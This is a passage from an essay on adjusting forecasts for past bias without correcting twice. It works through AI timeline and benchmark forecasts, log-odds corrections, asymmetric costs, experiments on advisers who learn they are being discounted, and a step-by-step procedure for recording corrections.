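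AI researchers outside the panel did far worse on one question. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. He had also thought this unlikely, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

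### Dates revised in both directions

For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median dates for human-level AI, so readers can see when they changed those dates and what reasons they gave. All figures in the table except those in the last row come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
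|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 early in the year, 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's change in 2022 is the clearest example in these records of a forecaster building a correction into his own forecast. That July he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and he moved his median ten years earlier. Before that, he had been making his dates later because he thought people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon. A user who moved his dates earlier in 2023 because of the MATH result would have repeated a correction he had already made.

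Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecast dates later during 2025. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his in August after talking with Greenblatt. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, but then saw that it hadn't happened.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reversed direction and moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI systems had improved at programming faster than they expected. They also noted that full automation of programming would arrive in 2028 if events kept to 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They had already used their own grading as a correction, so an outsider who stretched their new dates to allow for the same 65% pace would be making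 the same correction twice.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that most of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

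The group's scenario predicted progress that was too fast in 2025, but its model predicted progress that was too slow in 2026. A user who took the first result as a lasting bias and pushed the group's dates back would have done so just before new evidence supported earlier dates. None of the milestones has arrived, so it is too early to say which of the group's dates were too early or too late.

### One benchmark, two panels

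Two of these panels forecast FrontierMath scores, so they can be compared directly. The AI Digest respondents, answering around the end of 2024, expected 40% by the end of 2025 and were right. When Todd joined LEAP the following August, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI systems passed his figure a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026. The typical LEAP member thus gave a lower number than the AI Digest respondents, despite having at least seven months more information and forecasting a date a year later.

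The absorbed share therefore can't be the same for all AI forecasters. On this benchmark it was evidently higher in the AI Digest group than on the expert panel, if both started with roughly the old bias. It can also vary from question to question within a group, since the AI Digest respondents were close on FrontierMath but far too low on revenue. The direction of the error can also change from year to year, as it did for Cotra and the AI Futures Project.

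AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, should give a better test than the first one did. It asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. When the AI Futures Project invited people to take part, it told them that the previous forecasts had been about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The invitation publicized the revenue error to this panel in January 2026, and forecasts exist from before and after that date.

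The 2025 respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4 times in a year. Applying the same growth factor to $30.4 billion gives about $103 billion for December 2026, so a median forecast well above that would suggest that respondents had reacted to the miss, or at least to the news that revenue had grown 4.8 times. The forecasts cannot be fully scored until the survey year ends on 31 December. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already at $100 billion in July, so a panel that kept its old growth factor has very likely underestimated revenue a second time.

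## Choosing how much to correct

Even after asking what a forecast contains and testing whether its makers have changed how they forecast, a user will often know only roughly how much of the bias they have already corrected. She still has to settle on a number. She can add the full past bias, a fraction of it, or nothing, or she can re-estimate the bias using only forecasts made since it was publicized. She can also leave the middle estimate alone and widen the range around it, or set the forecast aside and correct a trend baseline instead.

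### What speaks for each option

Full correction suits forecasters who have had little chance to learn of their bias, or who gain from keeping it. For Edinburgh's tram, for example, even adding a full uplift on top of the planners' risk allowance would have been better than adding no uplift. With a fixed rule, planners also cannot avoid the correction by saying that they have learned from the past. But full correction does more harm the more the forecasters have actually learned.

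Research on economic forecasts supports adding nothing in many cases. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) re-examined patterns that other researchers had found in economic forecasters' errors, and tested whether someone at the time could have used them to improve the next forecasts. Most of the patterns would not have helped, although a steady bias in interest-rate forecasts was among the exceptions. *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data* (Croushore, 2010) found several periods in which forecasters kept missing in one direction, but these had nearly ended by the time anyone could identify them. Biases may last longer in a panel that forecasts four years ahead, because it gets much less feedback than economic forecasters, who publish every quarter and soon see the results.

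If the user can estimate the absorbed share, the formula for *k* gives the fraction of the correction to apply. If she can't, half is a reasonable default. Suppose she is confident only that the forecasters have removed somewhere between none and all of the old bias. A half correction then leaves a bias of at most half the old one, whereas full correction or none could leave a bias as large as the old one. Half is also the best of the three whenever the absorbed share is between 0.25 and 0.75. If she thinks the share could be as high as 1.5, the bias left to correct could be anything from the whole old bias to half of it in the opposite direction, and the same reasoning leads to a correction of a quarter.

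In a March 2026 version of his paper on correcting forecasts in real time, Croushore tested the half correction on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 1980 to 2018. He ran six tests, combining three ways of handling data revisions with two lengths of past record. Full correction every quarter raised the typical error in all six, by 6% to 25%. Half correction did better than full correction in every test, ranging from 4% better than no correction to 7% worse.

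He also tried correcting only when a statistical test showed that the forecasts had recently been biased. Combined with the half correction, this gave results between no change and a 6% improvement. None of the improvements was statistically significant, so the evidence that a half correction is safer than a full one is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than leaving the forecasts alone.

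Using only forecasts made after the publicity date avoids the assumption that the forecasters have learned nothing. But few outcomes are available at first, and none for years if the forecasts are long-range. Until some arrive, she can use this option only with errors from shorter-range forecasts, which may have a different bias.

Widening the range makes sense when the manager doesn't know which way the forecasts now err. Suppose the hospital panel used to be 10 points too low, its random misses have a standard deviation of 5 points, and she thinks it is equally likely to have removed 60% or 140% of its bias. The forecast is then either 4 points too low or 4 too high. She has no reason to shift the middle of the range, but the total standard deviation is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points. A range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome should therefore extend about 8.2 points on each side,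 instead of the 6.4 that would be enough for random misses alone. The narrower range would contain the outcome only about two-thirds of the time.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) shows that forecasts with nearly the same median can differ in how wide their ranges are. In 2022 his median for the top MATH score in 2024 was 80.7%, and the median of the AI experts in the persuasion tournament was 80%. But his 95th percentile was 97.5%, and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance of a score above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. Steinhardt thinks he did better mainly because he had practised judging how wide such ranges need to be.

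A user who starts from a trend baseline does not have to estimate the absorbed share, because a formula does not change when its errors are reported. The user can also run the formula on old data, giving it only what was available on each date, to measure its bias over many more cases than a panel could provide. In the video clinic example, the trend predicted a gain of 200 patients, from 1,200 to 1,400. If actual gains have averaged 120% of what the trend predicted, the user would forecast a gain of 240, to 1,440, regardless of what the panel had read.

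A formula leaves out anything the panel knows that is not yet in the data, such as a promise of new funding. Its bias can also change when growth speeds up or slows down, and it stays free of embedded adjustments only if people leave it alone. If an analyst replaces a straight line with a rising curve because last year's line was too low, the curve already adjusts for that miss, and adding the old line's average error would correct for it twice.

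### A worked example with AI benchmarks

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a user wants to correct the AI Digest survey's four percentage forecasts for the end of that year. Her evidence of bias is Hypermind's first-round misses on the two benchmarks that made the news.

She can't add the average miss of 24 points, because that would raise the forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified to 112%. Instead she can work in *log-odds*. For each score, she divides the percentage right by the percentage wrong, then takes the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, since ln(50/50) = 0. Scores above 50% have positive log-odds and scores below 50% have negative ones, without limit in either direction. To convert log-odds *x* back to a score, she calculates eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is always below 100%.

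| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Log-odds | Outcome | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 0.29 | 67.5% | 0.73 | +0.44 |
| Average | | | | | +1.19 |

Adding 1.19 to the log-odds multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 3.3. The Cybench forecast was 62%, a ratio of 62/38, or 1.63. Multiplying that by 3.3 gives about 5.4, which converts back to 5.4/6.4, or 84%. For the half correction she adds 0.60, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.8. The table shows the results, with signed errors in brackets.

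| Benchmark | Outcome | No correction | Half correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88.0% (−7.1) | 93.0% (−12.1) | 96.0% (−15.1) |
| Cybench | 82.0% | 62.0% (+20.0) | 74.8% (+7.2) | 84.3% (−2.3) |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 60.0% (+12.6) | 73.1% (−0.5) | 83.2% (−10.6) |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 40.0% (+0.7) | 54.8% (−14.1) | 68.7% (−28.0) |
| Average size of error | | 10.1 | 8.5 | 14.0 |

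With full correction, all four forecasts are too high and the average miss rises from 10.1 points to 14.0. Half correction lowers the average miss from 10.1 points to 8.5, but this result is fragile, so it is only weak evidence for correcting by half.

Most of the gain comes from Cybench. On the other three benchmarks, the average miss is 6.8 points with no correction and 8.9 with half the correction, so leaving Cybench out reverses the conclusion.

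The size of the shift is just as uncertain. Full correction would have missed by an average of 21.8 points if the user had learned the shift from MATH alone, and by 8.5 points if she had learned it from MMLU alone. If Google had released Minerva a day later, the MATH outcome would have been about 7% and the average shift −0.11, so she would have *lowered* the 2025 forecasts slightly. She also chose the two benchmarks with the largest misses. The contest's other two had smaller misses in opposite directions, and including them would have reduced the shift.

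Forecasts made after the publicity date are of limited help because the estimated shift depends on whose forecasts she picks. Hypermind's second-round forecasts, from the summer of 2022, imply a shift of 0.56. Applying that full shift to the 2025 forecasts gives an average miss of 8.3 points, the lowest so far. But Metaculus forecasts from the same summer imply a shift of about 0.02, which is practically no correction. Neither group is the AI Digest panel, whose respondents may never have had the old bias.

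The two lessons and four tests show that a full correction can easily overshoot when the user bases it on a few famous misses. They can't establish that half is the right fraction, because they are few and come from different people forecasting different benchmarks.

The log-odds scale can also mislead near the top, because it keeps every forecast below 100% but the highest attainable score may be lower than that. According to Epoch AI, 5–10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are probably flawed, and all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the questions, so a corrected forecast of 96% should have looked doubtful before any outcome was known.

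### When one kind of error costs more

So far, errors of the same size have counted equally in either direction, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a bank's security team wants to replace some old software before AI systems can break into it unaided. The team's best estimate is that AI systems will be able to do so in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. Each month late would be four times as bad as each month early.

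Let *p* be the chance that the capability arrives before the team has finished. Finishing a month sooner avoids four units of loss with probability *p* and adds one unit with probability 1 − *p*. The team should move its deadline earlier until the expected saving equals the expected loss, which happens when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 0.2. The deadline should therefore be the 20th percentile of the team's forecast. If the distribution is normal, that is 0.84 standard deviations before the mean, or about 19 months from now.

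The best estimate is still 24 months, and the other 5 months are a safety margin. If the team becomes less sure of the forecast, for example because it can't tell whether the forecasters have corrected for past misses, the standard deviation might rise to 8 months. The margin would then grow to about 7 months, but the best estimate would stay the same. Under squared error, by contrast, uncertainty about the absorbed share made no difference to the choice between full correction and none.

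The best correction can also change when a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. In the benchmark example, full correction beats no correction once being a point too low is about one and a half times as bad as being a point too high, and it also beats half correction once being a point too low is about four times as bad. Someone preparing for AI-assisted hacking might then reasonably plan for the fully corrected scores, but she shouldn't call them her best estimates.

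Keeping the bias correction separate from the safety margin is useful even when the manager needs only their sum. Suppose the hospital panel forecasts 70%, and she again thinks it equally likely that the panel has removed none of its old 10-point bias or 80% of it. She expects 6 points of bias to remain, so she adds them to get a best estimate of 76%. If a missing bed is four times as bad as an empty one, she also needs a margin of about 5.5 points, given random errors of 5 points and her uncertainty about how much bias the panel has removed, so she staffs for 81.5%.

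She has now added more than the full old bias, though she doesn't believe the panel is that far off. If she records only the 81.5%, a colleague who needs a middle estimate, for instance to predict the hospital's income, will use a number that is too high, and a later reviewer may mistake her margin for bias and remove it. The panel's 70% may already include a margin too, since Croushore notes that a biased forecast can be the best one for forecasters when errors in one direction are worse for them than errors in the other.

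### When forecasters expect the correction

Once a correction becomes routine, forecasters may adjust their forecasts to offset it. Suppose the panel has fixed its method and believes that patients will fill 72% of the beds. The panel wants the manager to staff correctly and knows that she always adds 10 points, so it publishes 62%. She staffs for 72%, which matches the share of beds that patients fill.

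Her staffing is right, but the records are now misleading. The published forecast was 10 points too low, so next year she will find more evidence that the panel is biased and that her correction works. Anyone else who relies on the 62% will have too few staff. If she reads about double correction and halves her adjustment without telling the panel, she will be 5 points short. The record would look the same if the panel hadn't fixed its method because she would correct the result anyway.

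The result is worse when forecasters have their own reasons to want a high or low number. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when advisers know that their audience has been warned about them. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. They had 147 students value six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the advice and made their own estimate. Estimators earned more for being accurate. In two of the three groups, advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and in one of those two the estimator learned this from a note under the advice.

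| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, no warning | Adviser paid for high estimates, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The warning more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. When warned, estimators moved less than $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice rose by $4. Their errors grew and they seemed to earn less, about $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, although the difference in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

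The students tended to undervalue the jars. The inflated advice offset the warned estimators' low guesses, so their average was almost exactly right. Their individual estimates were nevertheless further from the truth because they varied more.

A second experiment largely avoided this problem. It involved 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, and each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds, so an adviser who gave bad advice could lose the partner's trust. Advice still averaged about $236,000 without a warning and $255,000 with one, compared with about $204,000 from advisers paid for accuracy. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000.

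*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons advisers may exaggerate more after a warning. They may be making up for the discount they expect, or they may feel freer to exaggerate because the audience has been warned. Both could apply to a forecaster whose users have announced a correction. But the advisers in these experiments earned money by misleading people, and many forecasters don't. Competition may also restrain advisers. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) reports a coin-jar experiment on advisers with reputations to protect, and suggests that compulsory warnings may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

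Budgets are a closer match to a routine correction. In *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication*, Krishnan, Marinich and Shields (2013) had 82 MBA students play managers who requested money for production. Each period, a student learned privately what production would cost, between $2 and $8, and submitted a request. She could keep any approved money left over or give it to charity. A computer playing her superior approved the request in full, cut it by a random $0.80 to $1.20, or ignored it and approved $5. Nobody told the students which rule applied, but they could learn it over five periods.

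Requests were most honest when the superior approved them in full, less honest when the superior ignored them, and least honest when the superior trimmed them. Trimming was probably worse than ignoring because padding a request helps only if the request has some influence. Students whose requests had been trimmed or ignored stayed less honest in the next five periods, even under a new superior who approved everything.

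Krishnan and colleagues explain this as retaliation for a broken promise of influence. Part of it has a simpler explanation. If a student honestly reported a cost of $5 and the superior cut it to $4, production didn't happen, so the student had to ask for about $6 to produce at all. A planner who expects a cut has the same reason to pad an estimate, and one who expects an uplift has a reason to lower it.

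Software practitioners report that estimates are both raised and lowered. In *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, Magazinius and Feldt (2011) asked 48 people at eight companies how often they saw estimates distorted, on a scale from 1 (never) through 3 (sometimes) to 5 (always). Raising estimates to avoid overspending averaged 3.2, managers ordering estimates that were too low averaged 3.0, and changing estimates before a negotiation averaged 2.8. These scores are based on respondents' impressions, and 29 of the 48 respondents came from one company, where only 17% of those invited replied.

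Professional forecasters may skew their forecasts even when they expect no correction. *Biased surveys* finds signs that economic forecasters exaggerate their differences to stand out. According to its model, their real beliefs vary 30–100% less than their published forecasts do. It found no over- or underreaction in the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for internal use, where they have less reason to stand out. The size of the effect depends on the model, but published forecasts, and so any bias measured from them, can reflect what forecasters want as well as what they believe.

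No comparable experiment has tested forecasters who expect a correction for an honest past bias, so how much they would shade their numbers is a guess. The simplest protection is to score them on the number they publish, before anyone changes it. A panel that publishes 62% while believing 72% can then expect a worse score, whatever the manager does with the forecast.

### A procedure

Most of these problems arise because several people change the same number without recording who changed what. The following steps keep those changes separate.

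1. Name one person who owns the adjustment. Nobody else between the forecaster and the decision changes the number for past bias. The owner should not gain from a high or a low result.
2. Ask the forecasters what their number already contains, and store it exactly as they gave it. If they have allowed for past misses, store their figure without the allowance too.
3. Write down the correction before the outcome is known, with its date, the past errors behind it, the assumed absorbed share and the date of the next review.
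4. Record the safety margin separately, with the costs that justify it and the name of whoever chose it.
5. Tell the forecasters in advance what correction will apply, and tell them before changing it.
6. When outcomes arrive, score the forecasters' own number and the corrected estimate separately. Don't score the figure with the margin as a forecast.
7. Revise the correction at each review. If there is no longer any reason to think that the old bias remains, set it to zero.

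The hospital manager's record for one January might look like this.

| Entry | Occupied beds |
|---|---|
| Panel's forecast | 70% |
| Correction (10-point old bias, absorbed share assumed to be 0.4) | +6 |
| Best estimate | 76% |
| Safety margin | +5.5 |
| Staffing level | 81.5% |
| Outcome | 73% |
| Signed error of the panel's forecast | +3 |
| Signed error of the best estimate | −3 |

The manager can still learn from the panel's error, even though she missed by the same amount. She had thought it equally likely that the panel's remaining bias was 10 points or 2. With random misses of 5 points, an error of +3 is about 2.6 times as likely if the bias is 2 as if it is 10. The probability that the panel has not adjusted falls from 50% to 28%, and the correction for next year falls from 6 points to 4.2. If the panel's next forecast is exactly right, the probability falls to 5% and the correction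 to 2.4 points.

For this to work, the manager has to keep her assumptions fixed between reviews. If she changes the correction whenever a number in the news surprises her, she will mostly be responding to chance, and two people who both react to the latest error can keep the errors going indefinitely. She should also allow for both of her starting assumptions being wrong. An error of −10 would be unlikely under either, and would be a reason to ask the panel what it had done.

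When outcomes build up gradually, users can review a correction before the forecast period ends. One of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 already looked too low after two months, so a user who had corrected it downward because of her overestimates in 2025 could have withdrawn the correction in March. But an early review needs as much care as a final one. Cotra had also forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how, amid news of AI proving many theorems, she decided that this forecast had clearly failed, then looked into it and found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. The owner of a correction should therefore write down what will count as an outcome when they write down the correction.
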